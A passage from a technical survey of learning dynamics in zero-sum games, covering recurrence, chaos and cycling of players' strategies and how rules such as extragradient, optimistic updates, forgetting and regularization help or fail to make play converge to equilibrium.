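The proof rests on a theorem that Henri Poincaré published in 1890, in his work on the motion of three bodies under gravity. Fiez, Sim and colleagues (2021) state the theorem informally in *Online Learning in Periodic Zero-Sum Games*: a system is recurrent if it preserves volume and every path stays bounded. For the theorem to apply, the learning process has to meet both conditions.

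1. The right space to look at is that of score differences (how far each action is ahead of some fixed benchmark action). The scores themselves may all drift off together, but the strategies depend only on the differences.
2. The rate at which a player's score differences change depends only on the opponent's strategy, and not on those differences themselves. This makes the motion incompressible, like that of water. A blob of starting points may stretch and fold, but its volume never changes, so it can't shrink to a point.
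3. The conserved quantity keeps the differences bounded. If an action fell hopelessly far behind, its probability would approach zero, and since the equilibrium gives it a positive probability, the distance from equilibrium would grow without limit. But the distance is constant.

Poincaré's conclusion then follows from a counting argument. If we follow a small blob of starting points and record the region it occupies after each time unit, every region has the same volume. All of these regions must fit into a bounded space, so two of them must eventually overlap. Running time backwards from the overlap shows that some points of the blob returned to it. The theorem gives no limit on how long this takes, and in a game with many actions it could take far longer than anyone would play.

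Step 2 alone prevents the learning rule from drawing a whole region of score differences into one point, because that would shrink the region's volume. This result needs no conserved quantity or particular regularizer, only that a player's scores respond to the opponent. But strategies can still converge, because score differences can go to infinity at constant volume while the strategies they produce settle down. This happens when the probability of playing an action approaches zero.

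Play remains recurrent under several changes to the set-up. Mertikopoulos and colleagues extend the result to networks in which each player plays zero-sum games with its neighbours, provided there is an interior equilibrium. Fiez and colleagues let the payoffs vary periodically, as they might between two firms in a seasonal market, and prove that play is still recurrent if the equilibrium stays the same. However, the players' average strategies may no longer match the equilibrium. This can happen if the payoffs take exactly as long to repeat as the players take to complete a circuit. The stakes are then low at the same part of every circuit, so the players learn slowly there, and the extra time they spend there pulls their averages to one side.

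*Poincaré Recurrence, Cycles and Spurious Equilibria in Gradient-Descent-Ascent* (Flokas, Vlatakis-Gkaragkounis and Piliouras, 2019) studies players who each adjust the parameters of a smooth function that outputs their strategy, instead of setting their probabilities directly. Cycles and recurrence still occur, but the players can also get stuck where a function is flat, even if that point is not an equilibrium of the underlying game.

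### When some actions die out

The argument for a constant distance needs an interior equilibrium. Suppose that the second player in matching pennies has a third action, forfeit, which always pays the first player 1. No equilibrium uses it, so none is interior. Under the replicator dynamics, the ratio of its probability to the geometric mean of the other two falls as e^(−t), so forfeiting has almost disappeared after ten time units. The total distance from equilibrium shrinks at a rate equal to the probability of forfeiting. The players therefore get closer to equilibrium only while the second player still forfeits, and are then left going round an orbit of ordinary matching pennies.

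Mertikopoulos and colleagues prove a general pattern in which the players gradually abandon every action that no equilibrium uses, and their distance from equilibrium falls as they do so. This leaves a smaller game made up of the actions that some equilibrium does use, and in that game the distance stops falling.

If each player has just one such action left, play converges instead of circling. Suppose the top row pays the first player 0 in the left column and 1 in the right, while the bottom row pays −1 and 0. The top row is always better for the first player by 1, and the left column is always better for the second player by 1, so the only equilibrium is top and left. If both players start from even odds, the odds on the top row and on the left column each grow as e^t, so play converges to the equilibrium very quickly.

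The same authors conclude that play converges only if the game has a single equilibrium and that equilibrium is pure (each player uses one action). This holds for games with a single equilibrium, apart from exceptional starting points, but it is too strong for games with more than one. A counterexample is Moon's enlarged matching pennies, in which the second player can also play safe. Suppose the first player starts with even odds on heads and tails, and the second gives each of its three actions probability 1/3. The second player loses 1/2 on average with heads or tails but only 1/4 with safe, so the probabilities of heads and tails shrink as e^(−t/4) relative to that of safe. Heads and tails always earn the first player the same amount, so its odds never change. Play therefore converges to an equilibrium that is neither unique nor pure.

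Gradual learners also settle in Moon's game from other starting points that give every action some probability. The second player's probabilities of heads and tails shrink fast enough that the first player's odds shift by only a finite amount in total. The first player's probabilities settle somewhere between 1/4 and 3/4, where every point is an equilibrium strategy. In the same game, the averages of fictitious play swing back and forth forever. Whether gradual learners settle depends on whether the players can still gain from each other's movements once the useless actions are gone. They can in matching pennies and rock-paper-scissors, but not in Moon's game, because one player has stopped randomizing.

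### Motion without friction

The approximate equations near the centre of matching pennies, da/dt = b and db/dt = −a, also describe a weight on a spring. The first player's distance from even odds corresponds to the weight's position, and the second player's to its velocity. The weight is moving fastest when it passes through its resting position, so it overshoots, just as the first player overshoots even odds at time 1.64.

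Bailey and Piliouras (2019), in *Multi-Agent Learning in Network Zero-Sum Games is a Hamiltonian System*, show that this is more than an analogy. A Hamiltonian system, in physics, has a position q, a momentum p and an energy H(q, p), and moves according to

dq/dt = ∂H/∂p, dp/dt = −∂H/∂q.

Hamiltonian systems, such as a frictionless spring or the planets in their orbits, conserve energy and preserve volume. For two players who follow the regularized leader, the position is the running total of the first player's strategy (the time it has spent on each action so far), and the momentum is its running scores. Each player chooses the strategy that maximizes its score minus a penalty, and the energy is the sum of the two maximum values. With these definitions, learning in a zero-sum game obeys Hamilton's equations exactly. Josef Hofbauer had found a Hamiltonian structure for the special case of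 replicator dynamics in 1996.

When the equilibrium is interior, the energy equals a measure of distance to it plus a constant. If strategies stay away from the edges, this distance therefore stays constant, whatever the regularizer. If play can touch the edges, as in the projection dynamics, the distance may vary, but play always stays at least some fixed positive distance from the equilibrium.

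A real spring comes to rest because friction drains its energy. Follow-the-regularized-leader has no equivalent of friction, so the players keep circling, although players who gradually forget old payoffs do have something like it. Actual players must also adjust in steps, and plain steps carry them farther from the equilibrium, because a step along the tangent of a circle ends outside it.

Bailey and Piliouras argue more broadly that describing a game by its equilibrium is as inadequate as describing the Earth and the Moon by a single point. This seems right about where the players are at any moment, but it slightly understates the equilibrium's importance. In these games, the equilibrium is still the centre of the motion and the point to which the averages converge.

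### Chaos in rock-paper-scissors

*Chaos in learning a simple two-person game* (Sato, Akiyama and Farmer, 2002) shows that learning can be chaotic in a modified version of rock-paper-scissors, meaning that two almost identical starting points lead to paths that separate exponentially fast. In this version, a tie gives the first player a payoff of ε and the second player −ε, where ε lies between −1 and 1. The paper's example is two broadcasters each choosing sports, news or drama for the same time slot. The audience's preferences among the three run in a circle, and when both companies show the same thing, it prefers one company's version. The only equilibrium is still for both players to play each action a third of the time.

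They simulated the replicator dynamics from 25 starting points. Both players always began with rock at 50 per cent. The second player split the rest equally between paper and scissors, while the first player's initial share of paper ranged from 1 to 25 per cent. To detect chaos, they computed Lyapunov exponents for the first five starting points. A small difference between nearby paths grows on average as e^(λt), where λ is the largest exponent, so λ is zero for regular motion and positive for chaos.

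| First player's initial share of paper | λ at ε = 0 | λ at ε = 0.25 | λ at ε = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.001 | 0.049 | 0.062 |
| 2% | 0.001 | 0.035 | 0.035 |
| 3% | 0.000 | 0.017 | 0.028 |
| 4% | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.012 |
| 5% | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.000 |

In the ordinary game, with ε = 0, the simulations showed only regular motion, for which the true exponents are all zero. The values of 0.001 in that column therefore indicate the size of the numerical error, and even the smallest exponent among the chaotic cases is well above it. At ε = 0.25 the first three starting points are chaotic, and at ε = 0.5 the first four are. An exponent of 0.049 means that a small difference between two trajectories doubles about every 14 time units, while a circuit near the equilibrium takes about 11.

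Regular and chaotic paths are finely mixed. In the work with Crutchfield, Sato and colleagues set ε = 0.5 and compared starting points with the same value of the conserved quantity. When the first player initially played rock 5, 6 or 8 per cent of the time, the motion was chaotic, with exponents of 0.036, 0.042 and 0.026. At 7 per cent, the motion was regular, with an exponent of 0.0005.

All this depends on the game being exactly zero-sum. If a tie instead subtracts 0.1 from the first player's payoff and adds 0.05 to the second's, the distance from equilibrium is no longer constant. Sato and colleagues report that the players then approach the edges of the strategy space and switch from nearly pure rock to paper to scissors, staying with each move longer than the last, much as they do in fictitious play.

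The same paper proposes that chaos explains how clever players could fail to reach equilibrium. If an opponent's learning follows a regular path, even a player who extrapolates crudely can exploit it, so a regular cycle should not last between intelligent players. A chaotic path is harder to extrapolate, and the paper conjectures that sufficiently sophisticated learners will end up either at an equilibrium or in chaos. But the measured exponents suggest that chaos gives rather little protection against exploitation. At the largest exponent, 0.062, an error of 0.001 in a probability takes roughly 75 time units to grow to 0.1, which is about seven circuits near the equilibrium. An opponent who knows a player's current strategy can also profit immediately by playing a best response, without forecasting anything.

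Chaos does not raise the limit on regret either. If a player starts with paper at 1 per cent, its total regret can never exceed ln 100, or about 4.6, whether its path is regular or chaotic. This limit holds for continuous learning in zero-sum games, but not for chaotic play in general. *Heterogeneity, reinforcement learning, and chaos in population games* describes games among many learners with fixed step sizes, where play is chaotic but not recurrent and regret can be large.

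## Do larger or smaller steps stop the circling?

Players who meet in rounds can't adjust continuously. They play, see what each action would have earned, change their odds by an amount that depends on a step size, and play again. The question is whether a well-chosen step size can turn the circles of the previous section into a path that ends at the equilibrium.

The simplest test has one number per player. One player chooses x and wants the product xy to be small, the other chooses y and wants it to be large, and both may pick any number, positive or negative. The only equilibrium is (0, 0). Near its centre matching pennies has the same form, with x and y as deviations from even odds. In gradient descent-ascent, each player moves by s times the slope of the payoff, in the direction that benefits it. If both move simultaneously, then

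x′ = x − sy, y′ = y + sx,

x′² + y′² = (x − sy)² + (y + sx)² = (1 + s²)(x² + y²).

The terms −2sxy and +2sxy cancel, so the distance from equilibrium grows by a factor of √(1 + s²) every round, wherever the players are. With s = 0.1, the distance is about 1.64 times its initial value after 100 rounds and about 145 times after 1,000.

| Step size s | Rounds per circuit | Growth in distance per circuit | Rounds needed to double the distance |
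|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8 | 16 times | 2 |
| 0.1 | 63 | 1.37 times | 140 |
| 0.01 | 628 | 1.03 times | 13,900 |
| 0.001 | 6,283 | 1.003 times | 1.4 million |

Smaller steps slow the outward spiral, but no positive step size reverses it. Flokas and colleagues prove that the same kind of growth occurs when the players adjust the parameters of a smooth function instead of their strategies.

### Steps that shrink

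A common remedy is to start with large steps and shrink them, usually in proportion to 1/√t in round t. In the xy game, each round still multiplies the players' distance from equilibrium by √(1 + s²), where s is that round's step size. This factor is always above 1, so the players move farther away every round under any schedule. The schedule affects only how far they go and how their averages behave.

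| Step in round t | Distance after 100 rounds | After 1,000 rounds | Eventually | Average strategies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/√t | 10.0 times | 31.6 times | no limit | keep circling |
| 1/t^(3/4) | 2.7 times | 2.9 times | 3.0 times | approach equilibrium |
| 1/t | 1.9 times | 1.9 times | 1.9 times | keep circling |

With steps of 1/t, the players keep circling, but they slow down so much that each circuit takes about 535 times as many rounds as the one before. The average therefore depends mostly on the latest part of the circuit, so it circles too. Steps of 1/t^(3/4) shrink fast enough to keep the players' distance from equilibrium bounded, but slowly enough for the average to cover many circuits.

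When strategies are probabilities, the distance from equilibrium can't grow forever, because probabilities must stay between 0 and 1. The usual step size, of order 1/√t, is enough to make the average strategies converge. Each player's total regret after T rounds is at most of order √T, so the gap of the average strategies is at most of order 1/√T. This doesn't guarantee that the current strategies converge.

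### Multiplicative weights drift to the edge

Bailey and Piliouras (2018), in *Multiplicative Weights Update in Zero-Sum Games*, and Cheung (2018), in *Multiplicative Weights Updates with Constant Step-Size in Graphical Constant-Sum Games*, independently showed that two players who use multiplicative weights move away from any interior equilibrium and towards the boundary, where some action has probability zero. Both measure distance by relative entropy, whose total stays constant under the replicator dynamics. In rounds, the rule is

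x′_a = x_a e^(s·u_a) / Σ_b x_b e^(s·u_b),

and a round changes the first player's distance from its equilibrium strategy x* by

ln(Σ_b x_b e^(s·u_b)) − s Σ_a x*_a u_a.

- The second term equals sv, since an interior equilibrium strategy always earns v.
- Because the exponential function is convex, the first term is at least sū, where ū is what the player currently earns. The two are equal only if all the player's actions earn the same.

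The first player's distance therefore changes by at least s(ū − v), and by the same calculation, the second player's changes by at least s(v − ū). These bounds sum to zero, so the total distance never falls, and it rises in every round unless the players are at an equilibrium.

For small s, the rise is about s²/2 times the sum of two variances, one for each player, which measure how unequal the payoffs of that player's actions are. In matching pennies with s = 0.1 and a start at (0.7, 0.5), this implies that the first player's swings reach about 99.9 per cent heads after 1,000 rounds. By round 10,000, the probability of the less likely side at the peak of a swing is far below one in a billion, and a circuit takes about 560 rounds, up from 66 at the start. The players stay near the edge without coming to rest, moving from corner to corner in longer and longer runs, much as in fictitious play.

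Shrinking the steps over time does not make the current strategies converge to an interior equilibrium. The inequality holds in each round separately, so if both players use the same step-size schedule, their total distance from the equilibrium can't fall, and they can't converge to it unless they start there.

Bailey and Piliouras show that if the game has no interior equilibrium, the players gradually abandon the actions that no equilibrium uses, as they do in continuous time. But if they still have to mix among the remaining actions, they drift away from equilibrium in the smaller game made up of those actions.

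Randomness does not help play settle either. *Stochastic Multiplicative Weights Updates in Zero-Sum Games* (2021) studies players who learn from randomly drawn actions instead of exact expected payoffs. If the game is nontrivial and has an interior equilibrium with rational probabilities, then once play leaves a closed region that stays clear of the edges of the strategy space, the expected time until it returns is infinite.

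### Chaos in the accumulated payoffs

Cheung and Piliouras (2019), in *Vortices Instead of Equilibria in MinMax Optimization*, ask how far ahead anyone could predict such play. They look at the space of running scores, where continuous learning preserves volume, and follow a small blob of starting points from round to round. For multiplicative weights, one round multiplies the blob's volume near any point by

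1 + C s² + terms of order s⁴.

They show that C is a variance, so it is never negative. It is zero only in trivial games, where each player's ranking of its own actions does not depend on the opponent. In matching pennies the factor is exactly 1 + 16s²x(1 − x)y(1 − y). With s = 0.1, this gives growth of 1 per cent a round at the centre and almost none near the edges.

The volume therefore grows exponentially as long as every probability stays above some fixed δ and the steps are small enough. A set with large volume must be wide, so some starting points that were close together end up far apart. The Lyapunov time, which is the time a small difference takes to double, is at most of order 1/s². The theorem requires very small steps, no larger than 1/512 in a two-by-two game. The result also holds for part of the follow-the-regularized-leader family, and for players who use different rules or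 step sizes.

The same argument shows that some of the players must leave the interior. A score can change by only a limited amount per round, so the blob's volume can grow no faster than a power of t, and exponential growth would eventually exceed that limit. Cheung and Piliouras extend this to steps that shrink like 1/√t, with a constant that depends on δ. Arbitrarily close to any starting point is another from which some probability eventually falls below δ. This result concerns current strategies under a realistic schedule, but it does not cover every starting point. *Chaos, Extremism and Optimism* (2020) uses volume to prove that play strays far from equilibrium in almost all zero-sum games. Ordinary rock-paper-scissors fails one of the proof's assumptions, although the relative-entropy argument still applies there.

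Cheung and Piliouras's conclusion that no meaningful prediction about day-to-day play is possible seems too strong. In the xy game, simultaneous steps also expand area by 1 + s² per round, yet the players follow a regular spiral that a short formula describes. With s = 0.1, an initial error of 0.001 grows to 0.145 after 1,000 rounds, but the spiral also grows 145-fold, so the relative error is unchanged. Expanding volume proves that small differences grow, but it does not by itself produce the intertwined regular and irregular paths that Sato and colleagues found in rock-paper-scissors.

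### Taking turns

A small change in timing removes the outward spiral. Bailey, Gidel and Piliouras (2019), in *Finite Regret and Cycles with Fixed Step-Size via Alternating Gradient Descent-Ascent*, let the second player respond to the first player's new position instead of its old one:

x′ = x − sy, y′ = y + sx′.

Now x² changes by −sy(x + x′) and y² changes by +sx′(y + y′). Adding the two gives s(x′y′ − xy), so the quantity

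x² + y² − sxy

never changes. For s below 2, this confines the players to an ellipse around the equilibrium. If they start at (1, 0) with s = 0.1, their distance stays between 0.976 and 1.026 forever, whereas simultaneous steps would take them to 145. With s at 2 or above, the curve is no longer closed and the players can escape.

Each half of an alternating round also preserves volume, since it shifts one player's position by an amount that depends only on the other's. Because the paths are bounded too, Poincaré's theorem applies again and play is recurrent. The players keep circling, and Bailey and colleagues prove that they stay at least a certain distance from the equilibrium. Physicists use the same method, called leapfrogging, to compute planetary orbits, because ordinary steps would gradually add energy.

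An alternating player's total regret also provably stays bounded, whatever the opponent does. This measure of regret is more generous than usual because it counts each of the opponent's strategies twice, once against the player's old strategy and once against the new one the player chooses in reply. The player therefore gets credit for replying to a strategy it has already seen.

These proofs allow any real numbers as strategies. In *On the O(1/T) Convergence of Alternating Gradient Descent-Ascent in Bilinear Games*, Nan, Iyengar and colleagues (2025) simulated rock-paper-scissors, where strategies are probabilities, and found two phases. At first the alternating players hit the edges of the strategy space, and these collisions reduce the conserved quantity, bringing the players closer to equilibrium. Once their orbit is small enough to miss the edges, the quantity stops falling and they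 circle in the interior indefinitely.

For the averages, Nan and colleagues prove that if the equilibrium is interior and the step is small enough, the gap after T rounds is at most

(9 + 4s‖A‖)/(sT),

where ‖A‖ measures the size of the payoff matrix and equals √3 in rock-paper-scissors. A step of 0.19 is just small enough there, and the bound is then about 54/T, so 5,500 rounds guarantee a gap below 0.01. In games without an interior equilibrium, they prove the 1/T rate only for starts close to an equilibrium.

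### Can the steps stay large?

The players' average strategies can converge even if both players take large simultaneous steps and never shrink them. Bailey and Piliouras (2019) prove in *Fast and Furious Learning in Zero-Sum Games* that in two-by-two zero-sum games, gradient descent with any fixed step size has total regret of order √T after T rounds, even if the players don't know in advance how long they will play. The gap of their average strategies therefore shrinks like 1/√T while their current strategies move away from equilibrium.

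In 2025, *Fast and Furious Symmetric Learning in Zero-Sum Games* extended this to weighted versions of rock-paper-scissors with any number of actions, for players who start alike and use the same rule. The result holds from almost every starting point if the fixed step is large enough. Large steps help the proof because they make gradient descent resemble fictitious play, with players repeating one action for long stretches before switching.

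Simultaneous play with a fixed step can still fail. Nan and colleagues ran alternating and simultaneous play for a million rounds on random games ranging from 10 × 20 to 60 × 120 actions, with a fixed step of 0.01. The gap of the averages fell roughly as 1/T with alternating play but did not go to zero with simultaneous play. This result may differ from the two proofs of √T regret because of what happens when a probability reaches zero. The proofs use running payoff totals, which can keep growing after that point. In the experiments, the players move each strategy back inside the allowed range after every step, which discards any overshoot.

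### Remembering the last round

The players so far choose one set of odds per round, whatever happened in the last one. A player that remembers the last round could use different odds after different outcomes. In matching pennies, it would have four probabilities of heads, one for each pair of coins the last round could have shown.

*Learning in Multi-Memory Games Triggers Complex Dynamics Diverging from Nash Equilibrium* (Fujimoto, Ariu and Abe, 2023) studies such players in two-by-two zero-sum games where the equilibrium requires mixing. It proves that memory adds no new equilibria. In the only equilibrium, both players use the ordinary equilibrium odds after every outcome, because an opponent could exploit any other strategy. In the repeated prisoner's dilemma, by contrast, memory can make cooperation an equilibrium.

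Memory makes learning less stable. Very close to the equilibrium, the players follow a separate small circuit for each remembered outcome, at a speed proportional to how often that outcome occurs. Farther out, the circuits affect one another. Fujimoto and colleagues find, by analysis near the equilibrium and by simulation, that the players then spiral away until they move along the edges, staying longer and longer near each corner. Small differences in where they start can also lead to very different paths.

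Step size can't explain this drift, because the analysis uses the replicator dynamics in continuous time, which has no steps. Under these dynamics, players without memory would stay at a constant distance from the equilibrium.

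## Which learning rules do settle, and at what cost?

Players whose choice probabilities depend on the last round's outcome drift away from equilibrium, but they can move closer if they use the same memory to forecast. Players circle the equilibrium because each responds to the opponent's current strategy, which is about to change. They can stop circling if they respond to the strategy they expect the opponent to use next, or if they gradually discount old payoffs.

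### Aiming at the opponent's next position

Korpelevich's extragradient method, from 1976, splits each round into a rehearsal and a real step. Take the xy game again, in which one player wants the product xy to be small and the other wants it to be large. Both players first work out where a plain gradient step would take them:

x̂ = x − sy, ŷ = y + sx.

Then they go back to where they were and take the real step, each responding to the other's rehearsed position:

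x′ = x − sŷ = x − sy − s²x,

y′ = y + sx̂ = y + sx − s²y.

The terms −s²x and −s²y are missing from plain gradient steps. They pull both players towards zero, and so supply the friction that a frictionless spring lacks. Each round multiplies the squared distance from equilibrium by

(1 − s²)² + s² = 1 − s² + s⁴,

which is below 1 for any step size between 0 and 1. With s = 0.1, the distance after 100 rounds is 0.61 times its starting value, whereas plain steps would have increased it to 1.64 times.

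The rehearsal requires the players to reveal their strategies twice per round. Optimistic updates, which go back to Popov in 1980, avoid this by using the previous round as a forecast. Each player assumes that the opponent will move as far again as it just did:

x(t+1) = x(t) − s[2y(t) − y(t−1)],

y(t+1) = y(t) + s[2x(t) − x(t−1)].

To see how fast this converges, write the two positions as one complex number, z = x + iy. The two updates then become z(t+1) = z(t) + is[2z(t) − z(t−1)]. A path that multiplies z by the same factor λ every round must satisfy

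λ² − (1 + 2is)λ + is = 0, so λ = ½[1 + 2is ± √(1 − 4s²)].

For s below 1/2, the larger of the two factors has squared size

|λ|² = ¼[(1 + √(1 − 4s²))² + 4s²] = ½[1 + √(1 − 4s²)].

With s = 0.1, the larger factor has a squared size of 0.9899, so over 100 rounds the distance falls to 0.9899⁵⁰, or about 0.60, of its starting value. The smaller factor has a squared size of about 0.01, so its effect disappears within a few rounds.

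| Step size s | Plain steps | Extragradient | Optimistic |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | doubles in 13,900 rounds | halves in 13,900 | halves in 13,900 |
| 0.1 | doubles in 139 | halves in 139 | halves in 137 |
| 0.4 | doubles in 9 | halves in 10 | halves in 6 |
| 0.7 | doubles in 4 | halves in 5 | doubles in 3 |

Players using optimistic steps settle very slowly when the step size s is small, and may not settle at all when it is large. At s = 0.1 they still circle the equilibrium, and each circuit of about 63 rounds brings them 27 per cent closer to it. In this game, they stop converging once s exceeds 1/√3, or about 0.58, because their forecasts then overshoot.

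Play settles only if both players use optimistic steps. If one uses optimistic steps with s = 0.1 and the other uses plain steps, their distance from equilibrium still grows by about 5 per cent over 1,000 rounds, compared with 145-fold when neither is optimistic.

Anticipation also works when strategies are probabilities. In matching pennies at (0.7, 0.5), the first player gains nothing immediately by moving back to even odds. If it looks ahead, it has a reason to move, because the second player is about to favour tails, and against tails the first player should show heads less often.

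A recent rule, forward-looking best-response multiplicative weights (FLBR-MWU), takes this further by using a large step in the rehearsal and a small one in the real update. As the rehearsal step grows, the rehearsed strategy approaches a best response. With a large rehearsal step, the second player's rehearsed strategy at (0.7, 0.5) is almost pure tails. With a real step of 0.1, the first player moves from 0.70 to 0.66 and the second from 0.50 to 0.48, so the gap falls from 0.40 to 0.35. Ordinary multiplicative weights would have raised it to 0.44.

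*Improved Last-iterate Convergence Properties for the FLBR-MWU Dynamics* proves that the gap shrinks geometrically, as cᵗ with c below 1. The players first reach an approximate equilibrium, whose accuracy depends on the small step. If the equilibrium is unique and the small step is small enough, they then continue to the exact equilibrium at a geometric rate. But c depends on the game and can be very close to 1. The paper also proves that FLBR-MWU is not a no-regret rule, so a player who uses it has no guarantee of low regret against every opponent.

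### Letting old payoffs fade

Forgetting produces friction without any forecasting. The reinforcement learner in the work of Sato and colleagues can discount its past, so that a payoff received t time units ago counts with weight e^(−αt). The number α is the rate of memory loss, and the replicator dynamics are the special case α = 0. With memory loss, the equation for each action becomes

dx_a/dt = x_a [(u_a − ū) + α(−ln x_a − H)],

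where H = −Σ x_b ln x_b is the entropy of the player's mixture. The new term raises the probability of rare actions and lowers that of common ones. It vanishes when all actions are equally likely.

Near the centre of matching pennies, if a and b are again the players' deviations from even odds and both forget at the rate α, the equations are approximately

da/dt = b − αa, db/dt = −a − αb.

These equations describe the earlier circular motion, but with the radius shrinking as e^(−αt). With α = 0.1, each circuit reduces the distance to the equilibrium by 47 per cent. Sato and colleagues find that if both players forget, however slowly, play converges to the equilibrium from every interior starting point. Near the equilibrium, play converges even if only one player forgets, although the radius then shrinks half as fast. Anticipation in the xy game had no such one-sided version.

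Forgetting also removes the chaos from zero-sum rock-paper-scissors. The equilibrium is stable if the players' rates of memory loss differ by less than ⅔(ε² + 3), where ε is the first player's payoff for a tie. This condition holds for any tie payoff, because the bound is at least 2 and the rates in the model lie between 0 and 1.

The same paper also shows chaos among players with memory loss, but in games that are not zero-sum. In the main example, a tie gives the first player 0.5 and the second −0.3, for a total of 0.2. With the second player's rate of memory loss at 0.01, the equilibrium is stable if the first player's rate is above about 0.055. At 0.025 the players settle into a repeating loop, and at 0.0198 their path is chaotic. Sato and colleagues report that chaos with memory loss occurs only if the two tie payoffs add up to more than zero.

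Random mistakes have a similar effect to forgetting because they also move probability from common actions to rare ones. *Replicator-mutator dynamics of Rock-Paper-Scissors game* (Chakraborty, Agarwal and Chakraborty, 2023) finds that mistakes can suppress chaos and bring the players to equilibrium, although some patterns of mistakes still lead to cycles. It also recounts an earlier result by Toupo and Strogatz for a single population whose members play rock-paper-scissors against one another. If a win scores 1 and a loss scores −(1 + ε), the equilibrium is stable when the rate of mistakes exceeds ε/18. In the zero-sum game, ε is zero, so any positive rate is enough.

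### Settling in the wrong place

Memory loss pushes players towards choosing every action with equal probability. That is already the equilibrium in matching pennies and ordinary rock-paper-scissors, so these examples understate how far forgetting can move players from equilibrium in other games.

Suppose instead that the first player wins 3 when both coins show heads, wins 1 when both show tails, and loses 1 when they differ. In equilibrium, both players choose heads a third of the time. Forgetful players come to rest where the pull of the payoffs balances the pull towards even odds:

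α ln[x/(1 − x)] = 6y − 2, α ln[y/(1 − y)] = 2 − 6x.

| Memory loss α | First player's heads at rest | Second player's heads at rest | Gap at rest | Time for swings to halve |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.334 | 0.332 | 0.005 | 69 |
| 0.1 | 0.346 | 0.323 | 0.046 | 6.9 |
| 1 | 0.466 | 0.311 | 0.31 | 0.69 |

Increasing forgetting tenfold makes the players settle ten times as fast, but it also makes the gap at the resting point roughly seven to ten times as large. The players stop there even though each could still gain by changing strategy.

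Memory loss is one form of regularization, which adds a penalty to the payoffs to stabilize play. *From Poincaré Recurrence to Convergence in Imperfect Information Games* (Perolat and colleagues, 2020) studies several such penalties for players using follow-the-regularized-leader in games with several moves and hidden information. The penalties guarantee convergence, but only to a slightly shifted equilibrium. The paper also shows how to recover the original equilibrium when it is interior.

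The remedy is to move the point towards which the penalty pulls.

1. Choose a reference strategy for each player, such as equal probabilities.
2. Let the players learn with a penalty for straying from their reference strategies, until they come to rest.
3. Make the resting point the new reference, and return to step 2.

Once the reference is an equilibrium, the penalty no longer pulls the players away from it. In the game above, with α = 0.1, the gap at rest falls from 0.046 after the first stage to 0.005 after the second and 0.0005 after the third. Within each stage, the players' swings take about 46 time units to shrink a hundredfold.

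Someone has to choose the penalty's strength and when to move the reference. Zhang and Stella (2026), in *Teaching an Old Dynamics New Tricks*, note that this is hard even when the payoffs are known, and harder when they are unknown or changing. In their simulation of rock-paper-scissors with continually changing payoffs, the regularized replicator dynamics oscillated widely around the equilibrium.

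They propose an older rule that needs no penalty, the Brown–von Neumann–Nash dynamics. Each action that beats the player's current average gains probability in proportion to its advantage, even if the player hardly uses it, and all actions then shrink in proportion so that the probabilities still add up to 1. In matching pennies this gives

dx/dt = 2(1 − x)²(2y − 1) when y is above 1/2,

dx/dt = 2x²(2y − 1) when y is below 1/2.

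At x = 0.7, if the second player's bias is equally strong in either direction, the first player moves back towards even odds more than five times as fast as it moves further away. Under the replicator dynamics, it would move equally fast both ways.

Because the players return faster than they leave, they spiral inwards. But this effect weakens near the equilibrium, and the available gains shrink only in proportion to 1/t, while the swings of forgetful players shrink exponentially. Noisy payoffs also prevent the players from settling completely, because the rule counts only positive advantages and so random errors don't cancel out. Zhang and Stella prove that play stabilizes within a region whose size depends on the noise.

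### Long records make players slow to turn

Optimistic players who keep all their past payoffs eventually settle without any penalty, but in some games the long record delays them enormously.

Suppose a multiplicative-weights player with a step size of 0.1 has seen heads earn 0.5 more than tails in each of the last 1,000 rounds. Its odds on heads are then about e⁵⁰ to 1. If the opponent changes so that tails earns 0.5 more, the player needs another 1,000 rounds to return to even odds. A gradient player with the same step size would need only 20, because it would have reached pure heads early on and stayed there, discarding any overshoot. Adding an optimistic forecast hardly changes either recovery time.

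*Fast Last-Iterate Convergence of Learning in Games Requires Forgetful Algorithms* (2024) proves that for a broad class of optimistic rules that don't forget quickly, including optimistic multiplicative weights, no rate of last-iterate convergence holds across all games. For any number of rounds, there is a game in which the gap is still large at the end. These rules can still converge at a geometric rate in each individual game, because the constants can be arbitrarily bad. *Improved Last-iterate Convergence Properties for the FLBR-MWU Dynamics* reports that FLBR-MWU seems to avoid this problem, but this has not yet been proved.

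Regret matching is another family of rules with long records. The player keeps a running total of its regret about each action and plays actions in proportion to their positive totals. One popular version, regret matching⁺, also resets negative totals to zero, which is a limited kind of forgetting but doesn't guarantee last-iterate convergence. *Why Last-Iterate Scale-Invariant Regret Matching Converges Linearly?* (Li and Huang, 2026) cites a three-by-three game in which regret matching⁺ and its predictive version both fail to settle. Earlier proofs of geometric convergence for related rules relied on restarting them from time to time or adding a penalty.

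Li and Huang study a version that settles without restarts. It adds an extragradient trial step and automatically sets its step size to one divided by the overall size of the player's regrets.

- While the players are far from equilibrium, their regrets grow, so their steps shrink.
- The total size of the regrets approaches a finite limit, so the step size approaches a positive limit instead of going to zero.
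- The strategies converge to a single equilibrium, even if the game has many.

Near a unique equilibrium, convergence is geometric if the limiting step is small enough relative to the payoffs. Li and Huang tested this on 216 random games, and the condition held in all 184 where the limit was clear enough to measure. The median ratio between the convergence rates their formula predicted and the measured rates was 1.000. But the rule keeps its full record of past play, so its speed still depends on the game, as the 2024 theorem requires.

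### When good play leaves nothing to learn from

So far, every player has known what each of its actions would have earned on average. With this full feedback, extragradient and optimistic gradient steps shrink the gap at least as fast as 1/√t in every game. Hait, Li and colleagues (2026) report in *Near-Optimal Last-Iterate Convergence for Zero-Sum Games with Bandit Feedback and Opponent Actions* that some other methods reach 1/t.

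Real players often see much less, perhaps only the payoff of the action they took. Researchers call this bandit feedback, after the slot machine or "one-armed bandit". The average strategies can then still approach equilibrium at a rate of t^(−1/2), but Fiegel, Menard and colleagues (2025), in *The Harder Path*, prove that the current strategies can't. They use a pair of games in which the first player loses 1 or 0 at random, with these probabilities of losing 1:

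| First player / second player | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|
| Top | 2/3 − ε | 1/3 + ε |
| Bottom | 1/3 | 2/3 |

The small number ε is either positive or negative, and the first player has to find out which. In equilibrium, the first player plays top with probability 1/(2 − 6ε), which is slightly more than half if ε is positive and slightly less if ε is negative. The second player's only equilibrium strategy in both cases is to play each action with equal probability.

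If the second player does play even odds, top and bottom both lose exactly half the time, whatever ε is. The first player then learns nothing from its payoffs. If the second player instead plays left with probability 1/2 + δ, top loses with probability

1/2 + δ/3 − 2δε.

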